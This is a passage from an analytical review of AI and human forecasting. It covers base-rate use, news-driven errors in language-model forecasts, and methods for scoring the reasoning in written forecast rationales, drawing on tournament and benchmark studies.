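The Good Judgment Project taught this method to its volunteers. Comparison classes came first on its ten-point training checklist, and a 2016 study found that the training improved accuracy. Volunteers who reported using comparison classes more often also did better. Karvetski and colleagues note that people don't reliably report how they reached a judgment, so the researchers trained a program to detect comparison classes in what forecasters wrote. The surveys of bot makers described below have the same weakness because they also rely on self-reports.

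### Where past cases are easy to look up

According to the Forecasting Research Institute, AI systems matched superforecasters on ForecastBench's dataset questions in May 2026, two months before the first named system ranked above them on market questions. Base rates are easy to find for dataset questions. A typical one might ask whether a company's share price will be higher in a month than it is today, and a program can download the price history and count how often the price rose over a month. Choosing which years to count, which was hard in the missile example, is hardly an issue here because the question's wording and data source nearly determine the comparison class.

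Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) objects that developers can prepare for the dataset questions because their types and sources are now public. The superforecasters saw the questions without warning in 2024 and had to answer many of them under severe time pressure. Time pressure probably hurts most on this kind of question, since a person with hundreds to answer cannot look up the record for each. A developer, by contrast, can write code that calculates the base rate and gives it to the model. The results on dataset questions are therefore good evidence that AI systems can use base rates accurately, but weaker evidence that a model would start from one on its own.

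Metaculus' Spring 2026 contest provides weak evidence for the same conclusion. Metaculus (2026) broke down the bot team's score against the Pros by question type. The bots trailed by 2.51 points per question on 63 yes/no questions and by 5.02 on nine multiple-choice questions, but led by 3.47 on 21 questions that asked for a number. In the second quarter of 2025, they had trailed on all three types, and by 23.2 points on the numeric ones. One of the Spring questions asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter of 2026. Earlier quarters give a starting estimate and a typical spread around it, so a forecaster who uses them has a large advantage on that question. Metaculus warns that the samples are too small to support firm conclusions.

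In the yes/no prompt for its own bots, Metaculus asks for the status quo outcome, not a base rate. In June 2019, the status quo was that North Korea was not launching medium-range missiles. From this, a forecaster can infer that "no" is more likely, but not whether the chance of a launch is 1% or 40%. That requires a count of how often the status quo changes. If Metaculus' bots write down such a count, they do so without being told to by the prompt.

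### Bots that calculate base rates

Some developers program their bots to calculate base rates. After the Fall 2025 contest, Metaculus surveyed 39 developers, 29 of whom had won prizes. Metaculus (2026) reports that among the prize winners, "explicitly calculating base rates in a rigorous way" correlated at 0.38 with the bot's score (*p* = 0.032). Six of the top 15 winners did this (40%), compared with one of the other 14 (7%). The finding rests on seven bots, so two or three different answers could have eliminated it.

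The link did not recur in the next contest. Metaculus' *What AI forecasting strategy works best* (2026) found a correlation of 0.02 (*p* = 0.907) between explicit base rates and average score among 41 bots from the Spring contest. The Fall figure covers only prize winners, while the Spring figure covers all respondents whose bots forecast at least 100 questions. Both samples are also small, so the Spring result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere between about −0.3 and 0.3, and the Fall result with one between roughly 0 and 0.65. A weak positive link would fit both results.

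Metaculus tested 33 features of the Spring bots, and four passed the usual threshold of *p* < 0.05. One or two would be expected to pass by chance if none of the features mattered, and none of the four survived a correction for the number of tests. One of the four was checking similar questions or prediction markets, with a correlation of 0.34. In the Fall survey, 34% of winners and no non-winners had looked up similar questions that had already been settled, which is a way of building a comparison class. But the Spring item also covers bots that read the current market price on a similar question, which would raise their scores without any use of base rates.

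Even a strong correlation would leave several explanations open. Only 48 of the 180 scored bots had a developer who answered the Spring survey, and 62% of those 48 had won prizes, because winners had to respond. Developers who calculate base rates may also spend more time and money on everything else. Some may say they calculate base rates rigorously but do it badly, which would hide a real benefit. The survey also covers only what developers built, and a strong model may work out base rates without being told to, so a bot whose developer answered "no" may still use them on every question. If the newest models do this more often, the correlation would shrink from one contest to the next even if base rates mattered just as much.

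In Metaculus' *Strategy advice from AI forecasting bot makers* (2026), an anonymous developer called starting from base rates "the single biggest lever" in their bot. Their software calculates a base rate for the type of question before the model sees any news, then limits how far the model can move the forecast from there. If the base rate is 9% and the limit is ten points, the bot submits 19% even if the model reads an alarming article and estimates 40%. This protects against overreacting to a vivid story, but it also holds the forecast at 19% when the news is that a launch has been announced for the next morning. ManticAI, the best outside entrant in the first quarter of 2025, also told Wilson and Bash of Metaculus that its system applied base rates and a bias toward the status quo. None of these developers reported testing their bot with and without base rates, so the practice could be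 a habit of careful developers more than a cause of their success.

### Leaning toward "no"

A model can appear to use base rates just by giving low probabilities. Most forecasting questions resolve "no" because their writers have to define an event narrowly and set a deadline for it, so a model that leans toward "no" on everything will often be right.

Asking the opposite question distinguishes a model that starts from base rates from one that simply favors low numbers. A forecaster who gives a 9% chance of a North Korean launch before the deadline should give a 91% chance of no launch. A model that simply favors low numbers will assign too low a probability to both.

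Pratt, Blumberg and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?*, ran this test on PaLM 2, a Google model whose training data ended in July 2022. Their questions came from a market where more than 2,000 Google employees bet play money on future events. They compared the model's forecasts with the market's as of 1 August 2022, so neither had seen the outcomes. With a simple prompt, the model got a Brier score of 0.122, better than the market's 0.133.

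The model's success came partly from its low probabilities. It gave the events an average probability of 25%, and when asked for the probability that the same events would not happen, it gave an average of 60%. These averages should add up to 100% but came to about 86%. When the researchers used the second set of answers, subtracting each from 100%, the Brier score rose to 0.181, much worse than the market's. The model did better than the market on events that did not happen (0.050 against 0.090) and worse on events that did (0.341 against 0.259).

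Pratt and colleagues then averaged these last two scores, so that events that happened counted as much as events that did not. The market did better on this weighted score, with 0.175 to the model's 0.196. They concluded that the model's apparent skill probably came from its bias toward low probabilities.

The weighted score is a poor test of base rates, however, because forecasters get worse scores for using them correctly. The published scores imply that about a quarter of the events happened. Someone who said 25% every time would have got an ordinary Brier score of about 0.19 but a weighted score of 0.31. Someone who said 50% every time would have got 0.25 on both, a better weighted score despite ignoring the base rate. This may be partly why a prompt that told PaLM 2 to use base rates got the worst weighted score, 0.254. The ordinary score of 0.122 is well below 0.19, so the model must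 have had some ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. The reversed wording is stronger evidence of bias because it does not depend on how many events happened.

PaLM 2 is several generations old, and later bots probably do not share its lean toward "no" to the same degree. In the last contest of 2024, Metaculus found that the top bot was well calibrated. If it had leaned strongly toward "no", events it gave 20% would have happened more often than that. The Pros won by better separating events that happened from those that didn't. But calibration is an indirect test, since a developer can correct a model's lean with a formula fitted to past results. Reversing a question's wording tests the model itself, and researchers can use it on a new model without waiting for outcomes.

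Developers also add their own assumptions. One developer who used the standard Metaculus prompt told Metaculus they had instructed their bot to assume that 2026 would be more chaotic than the previous two decades. This implies that recent history is the wrong comparison class. The assumption could be right, but it would raise the probability of every kind of upheaval by the same vague amount, regardless of how often each kind has occurred.

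### When news displaces the base rate

A model may have a good starting point and then move away from it after reading news. Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, asked GPT-5, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 the same 150 questions twice. They began with about 10,000 questions from three prediction platforms, covering January to July 2025, filtered out trivial ones such as daily coin flips, and drew 25 from each of six categories. In the first round the models saw only the question and the date it was posted. In the second they also received up to ten news snippets from before that date.

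The table gives the share of questions that the models answered correctly, averaged over the four.

| Category | Without news | With news |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 47% | 59% |
| Sports | 52% | 59% |
| Politics | 67% | 68% |
| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% |
| Technology | 68% | 58% |
| Entertainment | 63% | 49% |
| All questions | 64% | 62% |

News improved accuracy on finance and sports questions, reduced it on technology and entertainment questions, and made almost no difference overall. GPT-5, the newest of the four models, improved from 63% to 66% and did not lose accuracy in any category, while each of the other three lost two to four points. One question changes a model's accuracy in a category by four points, so most of the individual differences could be luck.

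Some of the Brier scores that Karkar and Chopra report cannot be right. GPT-4.1 answered 88% of the geopolitics questions correctly without news but got a score of 0.40. If its probabilities had agreed with its yes/no answers, the score could not have been worse than 0.34. The prompt asked for a "confidence", which the scoring formula treats as the probability of "yes", but GPT-4.1 probably gave its confidence in "no" for some questions. The shares of correct answers do not depend on the stated confidence.

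Karkar and Chopra describe three kinds of error that recurred when models read news. The clearest case of a lost base rate is an example of what they call rumour overweighting, on a question about whether US tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June. Without news, the model answered "no" with a confidence of 0.85, citing precedent and the friction involved in making policy. After reading headlines from April and May that described such a tariff as "likely", it switched to "yes" with a confidence of 0.65. The tariff did not take effect in time. The relevant base rate was the share of tariffs under discussion that came into force by a given date. The developer who told their bot to expect a chaotic 2026 also guarded against this error, by telling it to give less weight to public statements and more to observed actions.

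The example of recency bias is a question on whether the S&P 500 share index would be above 6,050 on 13 June. Without news, the model put the probability at 0.34 and answered "no", which was correct. After reading about record highs and analysts' targets of 6,100, it raised the probability to 0.54 and answered "yes". The error is mild, because 54% is close to an even bet. The earlier forecast did not start from a base rate either. The model had argued that the index was near a resistance level of 6,000, a price at which traders expect a rise to stall, and that few trading days were left. The news replaced this argument with another, and the first happened to give the correct answer. A forecaster taking the outside view would have checked how often the index gains about 1% in that many days.

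In the third example, the question was whether applications for a program called MATS would open in March. Without news, the model identified MATS as an academic program that had opened its applications in March in earlier years, and correctly answered "yes". The news search returned articles about the Mid-America Trucking Show, which has the same initials, and the model switched to "no" because registration for the show opens months earlier. Karkar and Chopra call this definition drift. The model still reasoned from past cases, but used those of the trucking show instead of the academic program.

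The three examples were chosen to show how news can make answers worse, so they don't show how common such errors are. Search clearly helps better-equipped systems, since AIA Forecaster did far worse without it. The difference may lie in how the system searches. A model given only ten snippets can't look up how earlier tariff threats ended, but a model that runs its own searches can. Metaculus cites tests of AIA Forecaster in which this kind of search beat a single round of retrieval. GPT-5's results also suggest that newer models are harder to distract, although the experiment has too few questions to establish this.

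### Laboratory tests of base-rate neglect

Psychologists usually study base-rate neglect with small puzzles that have a correct answer. Suppose 10 in every 1,000 people have a disease. A test detects 9 of the 10 but also gives a false positive for 79 of the 990 healthy people. Of the 88 people who test positive, 9 are ill, so someone who tests positive has about a 10% chance of having the disease. People who neglect the base rate give an answer closer to 90%, because the test catches 90% of cases.

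*CogBias* (Huang, Zhang et al., 2026) tested three language models for a wide range of such biases. One group of tests, on judgment and decisions, covers 30 biases, including base-rate neglect. For each bias, the researchers used 100 pairs of prompts that differed only in one added detail, the trigger. In one pair, a company is planning a line of eco-friendly cleaning products, and the model chooses the line's chance of success from 11 options between 0% and 100%. The second prompt adds that another company recently launched a similar line and increased its market share by 25%. The researchers counted an answer as biased if the trigger moved it by more than ten percentage points, and 19.8% of the answers in the judgment group met this standard.

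That figure covers all 30 biases together, so it is not a rate of base-rate neglect. The cleaning-product example also shows that such a shift is hard to call an error. The other company's success is a past case from the comparison class. A forecaster who knew nothing about such products might start at 50% and, by a standard rule for learning from counts, move to 67% after one success. A forecaster who already knew of ten earlier launches, half of them successful, would move only from 50% to about 55%. A shift of more than ten points is therefore a mistake only for a forecaster who knows the record, and the prompt does not provide one.

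A later part of the study conflicts even more sharply with forecasting research. To find out how the models represent these biases internally, Huang and colleagues wrote two instructions for each bias, one encouraging it and one discouraging it. For judgment biases, the discouraging instruction is that "prior examples of similar situations do not reliably predict future performance", and the encouraging one is that they often do. The Good Judgment Project trained its volunteers to look for such examples, so a model that followed the advice against bias would move away from the outside view. A simpler instruction, to think carefully and rely only on objective facts, lowered accuracy in the judgment group by 4.4 points.

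The models were GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, all much weaker than the systems at the top of the forecasting leaderboards. They also could not look anything up, which may explain most of the gap between the laboratory and tournament results. On a dataset question, the software can fetch the whole record and the model only has to use it. In the cleaning-product test, the model has a single anecdote and must decide how much weight to give it. So the tournaments are good evidence against base-rate neglect when a system has the record, but the laboratory results are a reason to doubt that a model will look for the record when it doesn't have it. The tariff question falls between the two. Someone could have counted the outcomes of past tariff threats, but the model had only news snippets about the latest one, and its forecast followed the headlines.

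## How reasoning style is measured in written rationales

A forecaster can be right for bad reasons, so accuracy alone does not separate foxes from hedgehogs. A rationale, the written explanation that accompanies a forecast, gives more direct evidence of reasoning style. Tetlock's hedgehogs often wrote "moreover" and his foxes "however", and researchers have since turned such observations into scores that computers can assign to thousands of rationales. They also checked whether forecasters with fox-like scores were more accurate. People wrote all the rationales in those studies, which is a problem when applying the scores to language models.

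### Dialectical complexity

Psychologists have long graded texts for integrative complexity, which is how far a writer recognises different perspectives and connects them. On a scale from 1 to 7, a writer at level 1 treats the matter as simply right or wrong. At level 3 the writer develops at least two perspectives, at level 5 connects them explicitly, and at level 7 works through complicated trade-offs between them.

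Karvetski and colleagues, whose 2022 journal article is the source of the North Korean missile question, used a program called AutoIC to score rationales on this scale. One forecaster wrote that North Korea had fired several rockets in May, was not afraid of the consequences and would probably test again to annoy its opponents. This rationale scored 1.5. Another forecaster described a cycle of sanctions, provocation and aid, and noted that North Korea was humouring President Trump for the time being, that missile tests in 2017 had brought him to the negotiating table, and that too much attention could cause trouble with China. The forecaster concluded that a launch was possible but not very likely. This rationale scored 4.

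The program also splits complexity into two parts. Dialectical complexity measures how much a text weighs and reconciles competing views, as signaled by words such as "however". Elaborative complexity measures how much a text adds reasons for the same conclusion, as signaled by words such as "moreover". A hedgehog with ten arguments for one big idea could get a high elaborative score. Earlier research had linked dialectical complexity to lower confidence and elaborative complexity to higher confidence. Because overconfidence is more common than underconfidence in geopolitical forecasting, the researchers expected more accurate forecasts to show more dialectical complexity.

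### The comparison-class detector

To build their program for detecting comparison classes, the researchers took 100 questions from the 2019 tournament and picked two rationales for each, one that used a comparison class and one that did not. Without these pairs, the program might have learned to treat the word "gold" as a sign of a comparison class, because forecasters often use past prices as a comparison class on questions about gold.

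Next they counted the common words in each of the 200 rationales and trained a random forest on the counts. A random forest combines many decision trees, each of which sorts texts by a series of yes/no tests, such as whether "average" appears more than once. This one estimates the probability that a rationale uses a comparison class. The most predictive words concerned time ("year", "last"), data ("average", "highest") and comparison ("between", "than").

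To check the detector, one of the researchers graded more than 300 other rationales by hand on a scale from 0 to 3. The grades had a correlation of 0.52 with the detector's scores, so the detector is useful for averages over many rationales but often wrong about a single one. It counts words without analyzing the argument. For example, "Kim has been angrier this year than last" contains three of the words it counts but no comparison class.

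Even so, the detector's scores correlated more strongly with accuracy than forecasters' own reports did. In the last year of the Good Judgment Project, forecasters ticked a box if they had considered a comparison class. The correlation with accuracy was 0.15 for the ticks and 0.33 for the detector's scores for the same people.

### How closely these scores follow accuracy

Karvetski and colleagues tested both measures on two sets of forecasters. The first set made forecasts in the 2019 tournament and was hired through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. The second came from the Good Judgment Project, and anyone who took part in two years counts twice in it. For both sets, the researchers included only people with at least ten forecasts and rationales of at least ten words. They averaged each person's scores and compared the averages with the person's accuracy relative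 to other forecasters.

| | 2019 tournament | Good Judgment Project |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | 485 | 1,948 (counted per year) |
| Rationales | 27,507 | 69,263 |
| Correlation of dialectical complexity with accuracy | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Correlation of comparison-class score with accuracy | 0.18 | 0.32 |

These correlations account for a modest 3% to 10% of the variation in accuracy, but they are much higher than the 0.09 for volunteers' ratings of themselves as hedgehogs or foxes. In the 2019 tournament, elaborative complexity, which means giving more reasons for the same conclusion, had a correlation of only 0.11, about the same as the number of words (0.12).

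Length complicates all of these measures, because a longer text has more room for a "however" or a past case. In the 2019 data, word count correlated above 0.70 with the detector's scores and with all the complexity scores. In the Good Judgment data, the researchers estimated that each extra word added 0.006 to a rationale's dialectical score, while being a superforecaster added 0.09. A hundred extra words therefore raised the score more than six times as much as being a superforecaster did. Both measures still predicted accuracy better than word count did, so length is not the whole explanation among people, who typically wrote a few dozen words.

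The Good Judgment Project randomly assigned people to teams and training, which also makes it possible to measure how each affected their writing. After an adjustment for length, working in a team raised dialectical complexity by 0.08 and training raised it by 0.04, both small effects on a seven-point scale. Still, they suggest that dialectical complexity is partly a habit people pick up from having to explain themselves to others.

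### Explanation Quality Markers

Counting words misses a great deal, so the next method used a language model to read the rationales. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, June 2026) introduced 60 patterns called Explanation Quality Markers. The team, which includes Tetlock, gave each pattern a short definition in plain English and wrote down in advance whether it expected the pattern to go with better accuracy, worse accuracy or neither.

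The rationales came from the Good Judgment Project, whose full collection has 424,764. Many are stock phrases such as "Affirming prior forecast", which appears more than 37,000 times. The researchers kept each person's first rationale on each yes/no question if it had at least ten words. This left 55,463 rationales, half of them no longer than 35 words.

The researchers gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, the question, its fine print, the forecaster's probability, the rationale and definitions of all 60 patterns. The model scored each pattern 0 for no evidence, 1 for some or mixed evidence, or 2 for clear evidence. This cost about $400 in total. The researchers dropped ten patterns that appeared in fewer than 1% of rationales.

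A statistical method called LASSO then combined the remaining 50 scores into one:

Composite score = *a* + Σ *w*ᵢ*z*ᵢ

Here *z*ᵢ is how far the rationale's score on pattern *i* lies from the average, in standard deviations, *w*ᵢ is that pattern's weight, and *a* is a constant. LASSO chooses the weights that best predict accuracy but penalises large ones, so a pattern that adds little gets a weight of exactly zero. The researchers fitted the weights on four fifths of the data, calculated composite scores for the remaining fifth, and repeated this until every rationale had a score from weights fitted without it.

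For single forecasts, the composite had a correlation of 0.19 with accuracy, measured relative to the median of the 11 forecasts just before each one. When the researchers averaged each forecaster's scores over a season, the correlation was 0.51. The corresponding correlations for the older methods, including AutoIC and the comparison-class detector, were 0.06 and 0.39.

The figure for single forecasts is low mainly because of luck, which largely cancels out over many questions. The 0.51 is still weaker than the correlation for a forecaster's past record. When the researchers used one season to predict the next, past accuracy had an average correlation of 0.70 with later accuracy, compared with 0.55 for the composite. However, the composite can be used for forecasters who have no track record, as long as they have written some reasons.

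### The patterns closest to the hedgehog profile

Four of the patterns describe hedgehog habits almost directly. The table lists these four and three others relevant to the comparison, with each pattern's weight in the two composites.

| Pattern | What the definition covers | Weight for single forecasts | Weight for forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplification Bias | Reduces a complex situation to a simple view | −0.005 | −0.036 |
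| Inside View | Analyses only the present case, with no past cases | 0 | −0.027 |
| Extreme Confidence | States that the event will or will not happen, or is nearly certain | −0.019 | 0 |
| Confirmation Bias | Favours one outcome and gives evidence only for that outcome | −0.010 | −0.017 |
| Inevitable or Impossible | Calls the outcome inevitable or impossible | +0.011 | +0.014 |
| Dialectical Reasoning | Acknowledges factors that point to different conclusions | 0 | 0 |
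| Forecast and Rationale Align | Gives a probability that fits the likely outcome and the doubt in the text | +0.023 | +0.046 |

The two columns measure accuracy on different scales, so weights are comparable only within a column. The most negative weight is Extreme Confidence for single forecasts and Simplification Bias for forecasters. This supports Tetlock's original finding with a different kind of evidence, since he relied heavily on what experts said about themselves and these scores come from what forecasters wrote.

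Two of the weights fit the hedgehog profile less well. Dialectical Reasoning, the most fox-like pattern, has no weight in either composite. LASSO drops a pattern when others carry the same information, and forecasters who weigh competing views probably also avoid Simplification Bias and Confirmation Bias. The zero therefore means that finding a "however" or an "on the other hand" in a rationale added nothing once the other patterns had been scored, not that weighing views is useless. Calling an outcome inevitable or impossible has a positive weight, even though Tetlock's hedgehogs did this far more than his foxes. Many tournament questions concern events that have almost no chance of happening before the deadline, and "impossible" is close to the right answer for those, though certainty is a mistake on questions that are still open.

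### Better at finding weak forecasters than strong ones

The researchers sorted the forecasts by composite score into nine equal groups. Forecasts in the lowest group were 0.13 worse than the crowd on the Brier scale, and those in the third group were only 0.04 worse. Accuracy hardly improved above the third group. Among forecasters, average accuracy improved by 0.24 standard deviations between the lowest and third groups, by 0.12 within the middle third and by 0.08 within the top third. The composite is therefore more useful for spotting weak forecasts than for telling good ones from excellent ones.

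The researchers also compared the composite with human ratings. In the last season, other forecasters had rated some rationales for usefulness from 1 to 5. On 5,190 of these, the average rating correlated at 0.07 with the accuracy of the forecast, compared with 0.23 for the composite. The raters preferred long rationales. The square root of the word count correlated at 0.62 with their ratings but had almost no correlation with accuracy. The raters also barely penalized Extreme Confidence, the feature most strongly associated with poor accuracy.

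The comparison was not quite fair to the raters, because GPT-4o saw each forecaster's probability and they did not. The raters therefore could not judge whether the probability fit the reasons, which is the pattern with the largest positive weight in the composite. Some of the advantage probably comes from seeing the probability rather than from reading the text better. In a later experiment with different questions and forecasters, people's helpfulness ratings were slightly better than the composite for single forecasts (0.19 against 0.16) but worse for forecasters (0.33 against 0.46).

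That experiment also addresses a more serious worry, that GPT-4o may have memorized the outcomes of events between 2011 and 2015 and could have given low scores to rationales that pointed the wrong way. The later questions were settled in the summer of 2025, well after GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023. The composite, with weights fitted only to the old tournament, still performed nearly as well on 42,809 new rationales as on the old ones. Leaked answers can therefore explain only a small part of the original result.

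The other limitations are harder to remove. Karvetski and colleagues accept that a rationale can leave out reasons that are hard to put into words and include reasons the forecaster thought of afterwards. Their results are also correlations, so they don't show that adopting a pattern makes anyone more accurate. The closest test is the Good Judgment Project's randomly assigned training. The researchers compared 214 new forecasters who received it with 199 who did not. Training raised the scores on five patterns, including Statistical Reasoning, which covers the use of base rates. But the two groups were almost equally accurate, at −0.12 and −0.13 standard deviations, so people can learn to write better rationales without a visible gain in accuracy. Earlier analyses of the project found that training did improve accuracy, and this sample is too small to overturn them.

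The scores also depend on which model does the scoring and how. When Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated the scoring, it agreed with GPT-4o 82% of the time on whether a pattern was present. When the researchers asked GPT-4o about one pattern at a time in a sample of 500 rationales, it reported a clear mismatch between the reasons and the probability in 497 of them, although it had found nothing like this when it scored all 60 patterns together. A score of 2 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with the scores that the same model gave other rationales in the same way.

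### Two rationales for one question

The question of whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing before March 15, 2026, shows how the patterns work on a particular text. The two rationales below are invented, and so are their estimates. The first goes with a forecast of 85%:

> OpenAI will file. Building the most advanced AI costs more than private investors can pay, and only the stock market has that much money. Moreover, its rivals need the same money, so the company has no choice but to go public first.

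The second goes with a forecast of 4%:

> OpenAI has not filed, and two months remain. If companies at this stage file in about one year out of four, the chance for two months is about 5%. Its need for money could bring the date forward, so I raise that to 7%. However, it can still raise money privately, and a confidential draft may not count under the rules, so I end at 4%. I would go higher on news that it had chosen banks.

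A reading by hand, using the published definitions, gives these scores:

| Pattern | 85% rationale | 4% rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Simplification Bias | 2 | 0 |
| Inside View | 2 | 0 |
| Extreme Confidence | 2 | 0 |
| Confirmation Bias | 2 | 0 |
| Inevitable or Impossible | 2 | 0 |
| Dialectical Reasoning | 0 | 2 |
| Statistical Reasoning | 0 | 2 |
| Timing (uses the time left) | 0 | 2 |
| Conditions to Update | 0 | 2 |
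| Speculative Terms ("could", "might") | 0 | 1 |
| Forecast and Rationale Align | 1 | 2 |

The 85% rationale has one idea, the need for money, and the sentence that begins with "moreover" repeats it. It loses a point on the last pattern because "no choice" implies more certainty than 85%. The 4% rationale would also score better on the older measures because it has two competing views, several of the detector's indicator words, and 75 words to the other's 43. It loses a little on Speculative Terms, which has a negative weight in both composites, so hedged language can lower the composite score.

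A reader can also check the arithmetic in the 4% rationale. If a quarter of such companies file in a year, and the chance is the same in every two-month period, the probability for two months is 1 − 0.75^(1/6), or 4.7%. Someone who thinks a quarter is too low can substitute another figure and recalculate the forecast.

Small changes to these texts expose a weakness in the scores. If the second writer had kept every word before the last step but ended at 85%, only the patterns that compare the text with the number would change much. The first writer could also make the argument sound more balanced:

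> OpenAI may not need to file yet, since private investors have paid so far. However, the cost of advanced AI will soon exceed what they can afford. On balance, a filing is likely.

This version would score better on Dialectical Reasoning, Confirmation Bias and Extreme Confidence, but the forecast could still be 85% and would still be based on the same single idea.

### When the writer is a model

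Words like "however" are weaker evidence of fox-like reasoning when a language model writes them than when a person does. A person who writes "however" in a 35-word note has usually thought of an objection, but a model may write it because of its training. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and many developers also want balanced answers to contested questions, so chatbots produce balanced prose whether or not the balance affects the conclusion.

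Prompts add to the problem. Metaculus' prompt asks for the time left and a scenario for each outcome, so nearly every rationale from its bots should score well on Timing and Scenario Reasoning, and most should show some Dialectical Reasoning. Timing has one of the largest positive weights in the composite for human forecasters (0.032) because only some people remember to consider the deadline. Bots consider it because the prompt requires it, and a pattern that appears in every rationale can't separate good forecasts from bad ones.

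Length has a similar effect, since a model can write 300 words as easily as 30. Estimates from the Good Judgment Project imply a dialectical score of about 1.5 for an untrained person who writes 28 words, about 2.0 for a superforecaster who writes 83, and about 3.1 for an untrained person who writes 300. Most people wrote far less than 300 words, so the exact figure of 3.1 is unreliable, but a model that writes at length could easily outscore the superforecasters without reasoning as well as they do.

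These objections apply less to some patterns than to others. A reader can check whether a base rate rests on a real count, however polished the prose. It is also hard to make a probability seem to fit the reasons through style alone. In the human data, the fit between probability and reasons had the largest positive weight in both composites, so it is a sensible pattern to examine first in models.

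### Prophet Arena's scores for model rationales

In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) had Claude Sonnet 4 score the rationales that models wrote for a sample of 100 events. Their benchmark, Prophet Arena, takes questions from the US prediction market Kalshi and gives every model the same news summaries and market prices. It also measures calibration and the profit from betting on the forecasts.

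A special prompt first elicited each model's reasoning. The judge then scored the rationale from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent) on five criteria: choosing sources, extracting evidence from them, combining and weighing that evidence, moving from reasons to a probability, and recognizing uncertainty and counterarguments. The table shows scores for the last three criteria, the average of all five, and each model's Brier score (lower is better) on all 1,367 events.

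| Model | Weighing evidence | From reasons to probability | Uncertainty and counterarguments | Average of all five | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high reasoning setting) | 4.14 | 3.97 | 3.94 | 3.88 | 0.184 |
| o3 | 3.93 | 3.78 | 3.87 | 3.81 | 0.188 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.39 | 3.92 | 3.95 | 3.73 | 0.193 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.19 | 3.67 | 3.74 | 3.57 | 0.197 |
| Grok 4 | 3.33 | 3.48 | 3.66 | 3.48 | 0.189 |
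| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.93 | 3.39 | 3.75 | 3.41 | 0.194 |
| GPT-4o | 2.32 | 2.59 | 2.96 | 2.79 | 0.198 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.29 | 2.37 | 2.87 | 2.68 | 0.219 |

The six strongest models in the table score within 0.3 points of each other on uncertainty and counterarguments, but their scores on weighing evidence span 1.2 points. This is roughly what we would expect if competent models now routinely mention the other side but differ in how they use it. It also resembles the human results, in which Dialectical Reasoning had no independent weight. The models now leading the forecasting contests are newer than all of these, and they may have closed the gap in weighing evidence too.

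Yang and colleagues scored 11 models, counting three settings of GPT-5 separately. The average reasoning score has a correlation of −0.87 with the Brier score, so models with better rationales tended to forecast better. Much of this correlation comes from three weak models, GPT-4o and the two Llama 4 models. Without them it is −0.61, which could easily be due to chance with only eight entries. Here too, the scores may be more useful for identifying weak forecasters than for ranking the rest. Even the stronger correlation does not show that good reasoning produced the good forecasts, because a more capable model is likely to write better and forecast better for the same underlying reasons.

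The researchers checked the automated judge against people, who marked 170 rationales without knowing which model had written them. The human and automated marks differed by 0.42 points on average, and more than 94% were within one point of each other. This suggests that the judge makes few gross errors, but it is a weak test. Most of the average marks in the table are between 2.5 and 4, and two judges who mainly use the middle of a five-point scale will seldom differ by more than a point, even if they disagree about which rationales are better. The researchers did not report how much the people and the judge agreed beyond chance. The human raters may also have shared the judge's bias toward fluent, thorough prose, just as the Good Judgment Project's raters favored length.

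None of the five criteria tests for hedgehog reasoning. A rationale could use well-chosen sources and good evidence but still fit everything to one big idea, and it would lose marks mainly on counterarguments. The Explanation Quality Markers measure simplification and one-sided evidence more directly, but their weights come from human forecasters. Anyone applying them to models would have to recheck the weights against the models' own accuracy, because a habit that distinguishes careful people from careless ones may be shared by all models.

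### Whether the reasons determine the probability

A language model writes one piece of text at a time, and each piece depends on everything before it. The written reasons can therefore affect the probability only if they come before it. Even then, the model may arrive at its number directly from the question, the news and the market price, and write reasons to suit one it would have given anyway.

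Yang and colleagues give the example of two models' forecasts for a football match between Real Madrid and Al Hilal in June 2025. Both models had the same ten news items and the same market prices, which were 74% for Madrid, 15% for a draw and 14% for Al Hilal. GPT-4o gave 70%, 20% and 10%, and its rationale cited Madrid's uncertain defence and the possible absence of its striker Kylian Mbappé as reasons a draw was more likely. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave 79%, 13% and 8%. Its rationale also mentioned Madrid's line-up problems, but gave far more weight to the injury to Al Hilal's top scorer.

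Both rationales weigh one side against the other, so a score for dialectical complexity would hardly distinguish them. Each forecast differs from the market price in the direction its stated reasons suggest, which is some evidence that the reasons influenced it. But for Madrid's chance of winning, the differences are only four or five points. Most of each forecast came from the market price, and the rationales explain only the rest. Models in Prophet Arena that saw prices but no news did only slightly worse on average than models that saw both. So when a model sees the price, its rationale can be thoughtful and still explain very little of its forecast.

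Yang and colleagues also tested whether prompting models to lay out their reasoning changes their forecasts. They compared the Brier scores of 12 models under the special reasoning prompt and the ordinary one. For half of the models, the scores differed by less than 0.002. The largest differences were 0.019 for Grok 4 and 0.014 for Llama 4 Scout, in opposite directions. The researchers concluded that the prompt produces a structured summary more than it improves the forecast.

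This is weak evidence that the reasons don't affect the forecasts, because the ordinary prompt also asks for a short rationale and many of the models reason at length before answering under either prompt. Average scores can also hide changes in individual forecasts. If a model raised one forecast from 40% to 60% and lowered another from 60% to 40%, and both events happened, its average Brier score would stay the same. Comparing the probabilities question by question would reveal these changes.

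A model's probability can also depend on things its reasons would never mention. PaLM 2's probabilities, for example, depended on whether the question asked if an event would happen or would not happen. The tariff forecast that went from "no" to "yes" after the model read alarming headlines is harder to interpret, because the reasons and the probability changed together but the headlines could have caused both changes.

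A researcher could separate these possibilities by editing only the reasons. In the 4% rationale for OpenAI, they could change "one year out of four" to "three years out of four", correct the next figure to match, and have the model continue from there. The base rate for two months would become 1 − 0.25^(1/6), or about 21%. If the later reasons changed the odds by the same proportion as before, the forecast would end near 17%. A model that still answered 4% would not be using its base rate. A researcher could also delete the sentence about private money and confidential drafts, and the forecast should then stay at 7%.

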